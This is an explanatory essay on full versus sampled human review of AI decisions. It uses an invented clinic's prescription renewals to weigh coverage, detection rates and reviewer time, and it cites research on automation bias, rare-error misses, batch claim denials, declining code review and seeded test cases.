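# How Often a Professional Should Review an AI System's Decisions, and What to Record: Full Review and Sampled Review

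## What review is for and what has to be decided

In human review of AI decisions, a qualified person checks what an automated system has decided or drafted, then accepts, changes or rejects it. Review matters most where a professional answers for the result, as a physician does for a prescription or an insurer's medical director does for a refused claim. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This advice is much harder to follow when a system produces thousands of outputs a month than when it produces five a day.

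Suppose a clinic's AI system decides 2,000 prescription renewals a month. Twenty of them (1%) are wrong, and one of those errors is serious, such as renewing a blood thinner at the old dose for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. A careful review with the patient's chart open takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a quick review takes 30 seconds and catches 30%. The supervising clinician is responsible for all 2,000 renewals and has to decide whether to review every one or every tenth.

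The clinic and its figures are invented, so that different arrangements can be compared on the same numbers.

### Correction and measurement

How often a clinician should review the system's decisions depends on whether she wants correction, measurement or both. Correction means stopping or repairing a wrong decision, so that the patient whose renewal she read gets the right dose. Measurement means learning how often the system errs, and on what sort of case, so that the clinic can help later patients by fixing the system, restricting it or switching it off.

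The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data, makes a similar distinction. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* distinguish a "clinical loop", in which a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output, from a "learning loop", in which someone monitors performance after deployment, audits accuracy and notices when it drifts. AMIA also calls the phrase "human-in-the-loop" "widely endorsed but poorly defined", and part of the problem is surely that people use it for both loops.

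US drug regulation separated checking individual prescriptions from looking for patterns across them long before anyone proposed letting an AI system renew prescriptions. Under the rule in eCFR's *Prospective drug review* (the eCFR is the online edition of the US federal regulations), states must provide for a review of drug therapy before a pharmacy fills each prescription under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The review has to screen for duplicated drugs, harmful interactions, wrong doses, allergies and a few other problems. A companion rule in the eCFR requires states to examine claims data at least once a quarter for patterns such as overuse or inappropriate care among particular physicians or with particular drugs. Neither review replaces the other. A pharmacist who spots an interaction at the counter corrects one prescription, while a state that finds the same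 interaction throughout its quarterly data can write to the prescribers, send an expert to talk to them, or put some of them under closer review.

If the clinician reviewed all 2,000 of the clinic's renewals, she would stop most of the wrong ones, and counting those would give her an error rate. Reading every tenth renewal still lets her estimate the error rate reasonably well, because the 200 she reads should resemble the other 1,800. But she stops very few of the wrong renewals this way, because the 1,800 she doesn't read go out as the system decided them.

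### Counting the errors that escape

Coverage is the share of decisions that a person reviews. Full review means 100% coverage. In sampled review, a person reviews only some decisions, picked at random or at a fixed interval, such as every tenth. In triggered review, a rule selects the decisions a person reviews, such as those with low confidence, those involving high-risk drugs, or refusals. The error rate is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before any review. The detection rate is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong. An escaped error is a wrong decision that takes effect because nobody reviewed it or because the reviewer missed the error.

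Write N for the number of decisions, e for the error rate, c for coverage and d for the detection rate. The system makes N × e wrong decisions. If the selection pays no regard to which decisions are wrong, a share c of them reaches the reviewer, who recognises a share d of those. What remains is

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

Careful full review gives 2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 4. A careful 10% sample gives 2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 18.4.

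| Per month | Careful full review | Careful 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals read | 2,000 | 200 |
| Clinician's time | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| Wrong renewals among those read | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 1.6 |
| Errors escaped | 4 | 18.4 |
| Chance of catching the serious error | 80% | 8% |

Full review takes up roughly one clinician's whole working month. The sample takes two days, and over a year it would catch about one of the twelve serious errors. (These are averages, and the last row supposes that serious errors are no easier to spot than the rest.)

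Both arrangements take the same time per error caught, a little over ten hours, so the sample corrects fewer errors than full review and is no more efficient. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that compares the expected loss from accepting an output unread with the cost of a review plus the expected loss from errors that survive it. In the clinic, an unread renewal has a 1% chance of being wrong and a carefully reviewed one has a 0.2% chance, so five minutes of reading reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points. The reading is worthwhile if the harm from an average wrong renewal outweighs the clinician time needed for 125 reviews, about ten hours. If one renewal picked at random is worth reading to correct errors, so is every other, and the rule gives no reason to stop at one in ten. The clinic might stop there because it has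 run out of hours, or because its aim is measurement, for which it learns far more from the first 200 readings than from the last 200.

The formula's most important assumption is that decisions are selected for review at random. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with checking the reasoning of language models, measures both the share of all errors that a score selects for review and the error rate among the answers released unread. When a random tenth of the renewals is reviewed, 18 wrong ones remain among the 1,800 unread, so the error rate there is still 1%. If a trigger rule instead put 10 of the 20 wrong renewals among the 200 reviewed, the error rate among the unread ones would fall to 0.56%, and a careful reviewer would catch 8 errors in the same 17 hours instead of 1.6. For triggered review, therefore, c in the formula must be replaced by the share of errors that the rule selects.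 *Auditing the Judge* also warns that once the overall error rate and the amount of review are fixed, each of its two measures determines the other, so a vendor that quotes both has supplied only one piece of evidence.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) defines almost the same quantity, the fraction of an AI system's errors that escape auditing, but assumes that the auditor corrects every error he or she sees, which sets the detection rate, d, to 100%. This simplification is reasonable for the paper's problem, deciding when to call an expert. In the clinic, it would leave four missed errors a month uncounted, and increasing coverage could not remove them because coverage is already complete.

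When to review is a separate decision from how many cases to review. Review before release has to finish before the decision takes effect, while retrospective review comes afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, regards the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes sampling as "inherently retrospective", so that harm may already have happened when somebody finds the error, and adds that errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed. Any sample can miss errors in this way, but sampling doesn't have to be retrospective, although it usually is. The clinic could hold back every tenth renewal until the clinician has read it. It could also read all 2,000 a week late, in which case all 20 wrong renewals would take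 effect and the formula would count only those that nobody repaired afterwards.

### A sample built for measurement

Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, reviews a sample of claims solely to measure its rate of improper payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, does this through a programme called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing. According to CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program*, it randomly samples claims within each of several claim types, about 37,500 in total in some years and 50,000 in others. Nurses, doctors and certified coders then check the medical records behind each claim. The estimate must be accurate to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For fiscal year 2025, CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts the rate of improper payments at 6.55%, or $28.83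 billion.

The CERT sample itself corrects very few wrong payments. Medicare's contractors recover overpayments and make good underpayments on the claims in which reviewers found an error, but in 2017 the sample included only about 50,000 of more than 1.2 billion claims, or 0.004%. CMS's *What's the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program?* (2022) explains that the contractors also use the error rates to change their own procedures and to educate the doctors and suppliers who submit claims. To stop individual wrong payments, CMS uses other methods, including reviewing claims before payment. From August 2016 to March 2017, it tried this for every claim from home health agencies in Illinois.

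The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) and CMS have disagreed over whether a sample designed to measure an error rate can also show where to correct errors. In *CMS and Its Contractors Did Not Use Comprehensive Error Rate Testing Program* (2021), HHS OIG's auditors used four years of sampled claims to identify 100 "error-prone providers". Reviewers had checked $5.8 million in claims from these providers and found 60.7% of that amount improper, against a national average of 11.3%. The auditors wanted CMS to act against them. CMS refused, saying that it had designed the sample to estimate a national rate and did not promise precision for any single provider. It also said that the auditors had chosen the 100 for their high rates in the same years used for the comparison.

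CMS is right that picking the worst performers out of noisy data makes the group look worse than it is, because some of them will have been unlucky. But HHS OIG could also point to one provider with an error rate of 92%, measured in dollars, across more than 3,000 sampled claims, which bad luck does not explain. The sample could identify a bad provider when it happened to contain many of that provider's claims. The clinic's sample is much smaller. If a drug makes up 2% of renewals, the clinician who reads 200 a month will see about four renewals of it, and she would have to pool many months to conclude anything about that drug.

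Factories get more correction out of a sample by using it to decide when to inspect everything. Inspectors test some items from a batch, and if too many fail, they inspect the whole batch and replace the defective ones. The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plots the share of defective items that still gets out under such a scheme. The share is small when the incoming batches are very good, and also when they are very bad, because most of the very bad batches fail the test and get a full inspection. It is highest for batches in between, which have enough defects to matter but can still pass the test. A clinic that held each month's renewals until it had read a sample, and reviewed them all if the sample was bad, would likewise be well protected against a very bad month but much less so against a mediocre one.

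### The detection rate has to be measured

The 80% is the most doubtful of the invented figures. Toro-Tobon calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in US food benefits, also starts by assuming that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see, and then varies the figure. At 60%, reviewing only AI-flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. At 100%, it brings 21. Adding ordinary review raises these counts to 24 and 27. Failed corrections take as much of the reviewers' time as successful ones.

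A low detection rate also makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system is 99% accurate and the clinician reviews all 2,000 renewals without rejecting a correct one. If she reads them carefully, she rejects 16, so her agreement rate, the share of reviewed decisions that she accepts, is 99.2%. If she only glances at each one, she rejects 6, and the agreement rate rises to 99.7%. The clinic cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the system is good or the reviewer is inattentive, so it needs an independent check on the reviewer, such as seeded cases, which are renewals with a known error placed among the real ones. Even then, a single detection rate will not apply to every reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists complications that a model may need to include, such as differences in skill between reviewers,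 delays in the queue, and errors that the review itself introduces.

### The choices in a review arrangement

"Every one or every tenth" is thus only part of what the clinic has to settle. A review arrangement consists of at least six choices:

1. Coverage: what share of the decisions a person reads.
2. Selection: whether chance, a fixed interval or a trigger rule picks them.
3. Timing: whether the review happens before release or afterwards.
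4. The reviewer: who reads, with what expertise and how many minutes per case.
5. The rule for changing coverage: what result allows the clinic to read less, and what result obliges it to read more again. Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal depend on a rule of this kind.
6. The record: what the reviewer writes down, so that someone else can later work out the error rate and check the reviewer.

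The fourth choice may well have more than one answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns the review of individual outputs to an operator, borderline cases to an expert in the field, and the system's behaviour over time to its developers. The people who correct decisions can be different from those who measure the system's performance.

The clinic also can't make these choices one at a time. If it spends its 17 hours on 200 renewals picked by a good trigger rule, it catches more errors than it would in a random 200, but it can't estimate the overall error rate from them because flagged renewals differ from the rest. It also misses any errors in the renewals the rule doesn't flag, because nobody reviews them. Gibbs and colleagues address this by combining targeted and random review. Their method sends the auditor every decision below a confidence threshold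 and a small random share of those above it.

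## How many errors a reviewer catches

In full review, the detection rate alone determines how many wrong decisions escape. Careful review catches 80% of the clinic's wrong renewals and lets 4 through each month, while quick review would catch 30% and let 14 through. Experiments on people who check a machine's work have found detection rates throughout that range. Reviewers miss errors because they defer to the machine, errors are rare, attention fades, and they have too little time for each case.

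### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have led to a different answer. The most direct test is to give clinicians advice that the experimenters know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

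That gap is an average over all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

Some of the cases an AI gets wrong are hard enough that a clinician working alone would get them wrong too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI's prediction on cases where the AI was wrong. They were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the prediction. The wrong predictions therefore lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, but most of the errors came from the difficulty of the cases. When the system withheld low-confidence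 predictions, accuracy on these cases recovered to 62%, but this approach also increased false negatives.

The sources an AI system cites can influence a reviewer more than its answer does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions unaided, then showed them a language model's answer with its cited sources and let them change their answers. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The errors were the model's own. Seeing the model's answers raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer only 31 times (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, but in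 only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

Those are small numbers, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also point out that blind deference would have brought resistance close to zero, which did not happen. Still, if the clinic's system attached a plausible guideline to each wrong renewal and the clinician resisted at the measured rate, she would stop 7 of the 20.

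Other studies report far lower figures for automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, it occurred about 7% of the time "in its purest form". *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists adopted wrong AI advice, reducing their accuracy, in 12 observations, or 0.2%. That is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right, so it would be small for any accurate system even if users accepted all its advice. The clinic's quick reviewer misses 14 of 20 wrong renewals, which a vendor could truthfully report as 70% of the errors or as 0.7% of all 2,000 decisions.

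The largest effects come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023 and described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures to practice, since no real system was involved and 12 errors in 40 is a lot.

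Clinicians may not learn from results when to distrust a system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this on 105 physicians, who decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were worthless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. Although the physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding, they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice. A clinician who approves renewals gets much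 poorer feedback, since she may never hear what happened to the patient.

### Errors that are rare

Half the tampered advice in the Pakistani trial was wrong, compared with 1% of renewals in the clinic. People are worse at finding things they rarely see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Observers looked for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses were accidental "no" responses by people who had got used to answering "no". The effect largely vanished when observers could correct their last answer. However, Wolfe and colleagues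 still found it in a longer series of experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They concluded that observers who expect few targets require more evidence before reporting one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

The best evidence from practice comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

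These studies all used images, so it is uncertain whether the effect is as large for someone reading a medication chart. But the clinic has the conditions that produce it. At five minutes per renewal, the clinician meets a wrong one about once every eight hours of reading, and a serious one once a month. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, likewise warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs. Improving the system would still help. If its error rate fell to 0.1%, the clinic would have two wrong renewals a month, and a reviewer who missed half of them would let one through, compared with four now. But her reading would be less valuable, because the same 167 hours would stop only one error.

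### Attention and time

*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports Norman Mackworth's clock test, the classic experiment on fading attention. People watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

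Professional reading doesn't always follow this pattern. In English breast screening, two people read every mammogram, usually in batches and in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader take half the batches in reverse order. If attention had faded much within a batch, this should have found more cancers. Across almost 1.2 million women at 46 centres, the detection rate was 0.88% with the order reversed and 0.87% without. The trial doesn't show how well someone reads in her sixth hour, but it is evidence against assuming that detection collapses after 30 minutes in every kind of review.

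The evidence on time per case is thin. In a small 2015 study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% to about 27% at the faster speed. The clinic's quick review is ten times as fast as its careful one, so a fall in detection from 80% to 30% is plausible. *Stuck on Suggestions* found no increase in how often automation bias occurred under time pressure, perhaps because the experiment had too few cases to detect one. When the bias did occur, time pressure seemed to bring the pathologists' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

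Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) conclude in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that health care should not depend on human vigilance to keep AI safe, because that vigilance is generally unreliable. They call for designs that support it. Toro-Tobon adds another reason, the burden of overruling the tool. In his example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule that the doctor takes for a harmless cyst. To overrule it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks liability if the tool turns out to be right. A clinician in that position might see the error and still let it stand.

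### Reviewers who do catch errors

Reviewers catch most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a relative fall of almost 90%, after people corrected notes produced by speech recognition. The conditions were favourable because errors were so common that a reviewer expected them, and because a garbled word is visible on the page. The review notes that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which is close to the time the clinic's careful review takes.

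Some errors in a prescription renewal are visible in the draft, such as a dose ten times too high. Others are not, such as a missing kidney test, which the clinician finds only if she opens the chart and looks for it.

A reviewer who rejects more of an AI system's answers does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its recommendation in 395 of those cases, and were right to do so in 379. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct only 33 times. Altogether, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When the system is accurate, a reviewer who overrides it freely can do more harm than one who accepts every answer. The clinic's formula does not include this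 harm because it counts only the errors that escape review.

There is also some evidence against automation bias from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who hadn't, so the doctors evidently did not copy its content wholesale. The comparison wasn't designed to test whether they would have noticed a mistake in that content.

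### When volume outruns the reviewers

Reviewers in the experiments above had a manageable number of cases. In ordinary work, they can have so many that they stop reading them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) describes a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim for a test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that speed, the clinic would finish its 2,000 renewals in 40 minutes.

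Cigna called the account biased and incomplete, and said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company described PxDx as a simple tool for matching codes, without AI, that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services. It also said that the review took place after treatment and therefore denied nobody care. The last point is fair as far as it goes, although a patient could still be left with the bill. As for examination, 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, and a few doctors may have opened a few files. But nobody can read 300,000 medical records in 100 hours. Whatever checking took place was in the software's list of codes, and the doctors' signatures could add very little to it. (Insurance laws on who may deny a claim come up later.)

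Reviews are better documented in software development, because the tools record every one. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read on average.

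| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the fall in human coverage came from reviews with a comment, which are the most likely to involve reading. The median reviewer wrote about three of these a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It seems that each reviewer could do only a fixed amount of careful reading and could only click to approve any extra work.

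Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Developers reverted (undid) merged changes about as rarely as before, and the share of pull requests they merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The lost human reviews may never have caught many of the kind of errors that lead to a revert. Automated reviewers may have caught those errors instead, or developers may have given AI the safer changes. It may also be that the errors got through and reverts are a poor way to count them. He and colleagues note that revert rates miss many defects and incidents, and that a rising volume of pull requests dilutes them. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and without the company's issue tracker nobody can tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They claim only that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The clinic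 should be equally careful about how it interprets flat complaints after its clinician starts skimming, since a patient on the wrong dose of a blood thinner may feel fine for months.

The pattern extends beyond one company, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and the rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among the highly automated group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when tracking the same active repositories throughout. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026)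 found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review, even though about two-thirds of them came from people who did not own the code they were changing.

Coding agents may also ask the user for permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts. This agreement rate alone can't show that users are inattentive. But someone who answers dozens of prompts a day and approves more than nine in ten is in the same situation in which the visual-search experiments found more misses.

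Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) suggests that many users eventually stop reviewing each step. New users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work as a whole. This may be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption comes too late if an action does damage immediately.

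### Measuring the detection rate with seeded cases

Cigna and the software company could not have calculated their detection rates from their logs, but they could have measured them with seeded cases. Airport security has long used seeded cases under the name threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, checks whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. The 50 cancers that Evans and colleagues added to a hospital's workload were also seeded cases. Specialists missed 30% of them, and had no other way of discovering that rate.

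At the clinic, the clinician would need 100 minutes a month to read 20 seeded renewals, and someone would also need time to write them. If she caught 16, her estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If she kept catching 80%, the interval would narrow to roughly 72% to 86% after six months. The clinic could therefore soon distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors from one who catches 30%, but it would need a long time to distinguish 80% from 75%.

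Seeded errors give an accurate catch rate only if they resemble the system's real errors. If the seeds are tenfold doses and the real errors are missing kidney tests, the clinic will measure the wrong skill and overestimate how many errors the reviewer catches. Each seed needs a convincing chart and a block that stops it from reaching a pharmacy. Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Twenty seeds among 2,000 renewals double the share of wrong ones to 2%, and a reviewer who knows that tests are coming may read more carefully. This makes the measurement less accurate, though the clinic may welcome the improvement in her reviewing. Wolfe and colleagues found that brief training sessions with many targets and full feedback helped observers keep detecting rare targets afterwards, when several other remedies had failed.

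### Raising it

Many people recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with AI advice. Those who committed to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not lengthen their work. They deferred less but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A written first answer also lets the clinic see afterwards whether the clinician switched to the AI's answer or overruled it. If writing down a dose took the clinician one minute per renewal, it would take 33 hours a month under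 full review, or just over three in a 10% sample.

A warning on the screen takes less of the reviewer's time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In experiments with lay participants, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that even a general warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The traffic light requires three more models to examine every case, and if they share the first model's mistake, a green light may reassure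 the reviewer about a wrong answer, much as a plausible citation does.

The evidence for using a second reader is stronger, at least for medication. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues put nurses through a simulated emergency in which one drug vial was wrong and one dose was wrong for the patient's weight. Of the nurses who checked alone, 54% noticed the wrong vial and 9% noticed the wrong dose. Of the pairs who checked together, 100% noticed the wrong vial but only 33% noticed the wrong dose.

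If two careful clinicians in the invented clinic missed errors independently, they would catch 96% of them, and 0.8 wrong renewals would escape each month instead of 4. The second reader would spend another 167 hours to catch 3.2 more errors, or 52 hours per error, five times as long as the first reader. In practice she would catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and fewer still if she could see that her colleague had already approved the renewal. She should therefore read without knowing the first reader's decision, and the clinic might use a second reader only for the drugs that can do the most harm.

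Caseload limits address both fatigue and haste. Cervical screening laboratories have one, and the study of hurried radiologists supports the principle, but no trial cited here shows what the limit should be for someone who reviews AI decisions. If the clinic limited its clinician to 60 careful readings a day, which is five hours' work, she would need 33 working days to review one month's renewals. The clinic would have to hire a second reviewer, shorten each reading or leave some renewals unread.

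## Checking everything briefly or some things thoroughly

Suppose a clinic can't spare the 167 hours a month needed to read all 2,000 renewals carefully, and its clinician has only 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. She can read 200 renewals carefully or look at all 2,000 for 30 seconds each. The quick review misses 70% of the errors, but it still catches 6 wrong renewals on average, nearly four times the 1.6 she would catch in the careful sample.

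### How detection grows with time

If a fraction e of decisions contain errors, a reviewer who spends t minutes on each decision and detects a fraction d of the errors catches e × d / t errors per minute, until she runs out of decisions to read. Since e is the same for careful and quick review, the comparison depends only on d / t. Careful review detects 80% of errors at 5 minutes per decision, so d / t is 16 percentage points per minute. Quick review detects 30% at half a minute per decision, which gives 60 percentage points per minute.

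The two methods would catch the same number of errors if the quick look caught 1.6 of the 20, or 8%. The clinician catches 80% of errors in a five-minute review, so she would catch 8% in 30 seconds if detection were proportional to time. Brief checks of everything therefore catch more errors when the first 30 seconds of a review are more productive than the rest. If she needs a minute to open the chart and find the latest blood test, she will catch nothing in 30 seconds, so the careful sample is better.

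A small study of radiologists by Sokolovskaya and colleagues gives some support to faster review. If one reads its miss rates as detection rates of 90% at normal pace and 73% at double pace, the radiologists detected about 60% more findings per hour at double pace.

But a single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 8 of the clinic's 20 errors are visible in the draft itself and the other 12 only in the chart. A quick reviewer who catches 6 of the 8 and none of the 12 has a detection rate of 30%. The careful sample does better on those 12, catching about one a month. If the clinician replaced her sample with the quick look, she would catch four more errors a month but lose her 8% chance of catching the most serious one, the wrongly renewed blood thinner, which is visible only in the chart.

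### Rescreening cervical smears

The closest real test of this choice comes from cervical screening. For a Pap smear, a screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope, looking for changes that could become cancer. A smear wrongly read as negative can leave a woman untreated for years, so laboratories recheck negatives. Laboratories in the United States rechecked a sample of them thoroughly, while those in Britain rechecked all of them briefly.

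The federal rule in the eCFR requires US laboratories to review at least 10% of the cases that their screeners read as negative. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish this review before the laboratory reports those results. The laboratory selects the cases at random, but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

The same rule limits each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. That allows just under five minutes a slide, almost the same as the clinic's careful review. Laboratories may not use this limit as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener and reassesses it at least every six months. The New York State Department of Health (2026) has proposed a lower cap of 80 cervical and other gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each.

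British laboratories used "rapid re-screening", a brief second review of every smear slide that a screener had called negative or inadequate. Castanon (2020) reports in *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh screening programme, that experts first proposed it for routine quality control in 1995, and that by 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England did it. The recommended time was 60 seconds per slide, though practice varied. At least two Welsh laboratories added known positive slides, or seeded cases, to test the reviewers.

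*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of rapid review and compared them with older data from seven references on full rescreening of a random sample. The table gives the results per 10,000 smears first read as negative. Squamous intraepithelial lesions are changes in the surface cells that may precede cancer, and the high-grade ones are the most dangerous.

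| Extra cases found per 10,000 negative smears | Rapid review of all | Full rescreening of 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 18 | about 4 | 4.7 |
| Squamous intraepithelial lesions | 7 | about 1.3 | 5.6 |
| High-grade lesions | 2 | about 0.25 | 7.9 |

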